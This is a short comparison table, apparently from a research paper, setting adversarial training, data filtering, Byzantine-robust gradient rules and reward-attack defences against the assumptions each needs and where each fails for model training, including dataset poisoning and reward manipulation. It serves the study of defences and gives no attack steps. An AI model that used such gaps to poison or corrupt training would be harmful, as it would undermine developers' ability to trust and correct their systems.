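| Setting | Standard defence | What the defence needs | What carries over | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input changes of limited norm | Adversarial training | A distance within which the right answer stays the same | Testing against the worst allowed attack | Text has no agreed distance |
| Poisoning of a fixed dataset | Filtering, certified bounds | Clean examples that look alike, and data that stay fixed | Checks on demonstrations, labels and prompts | In reinforcement learning, the data depend on the current model |
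| Dishonest nodes sending gradients | Krum and similar rules | Enough honest nodes, whose gradients roughly agree | Protection for systems that exchange gradients or weight updates | Honest completions are meant to differ |
| Changed rewards | Detection, robust training | A limit on how much the attacker changes the rewards | Analysis of platforms and services that falsify labels or scores | An attack can succeed without changing or lowering any reward |
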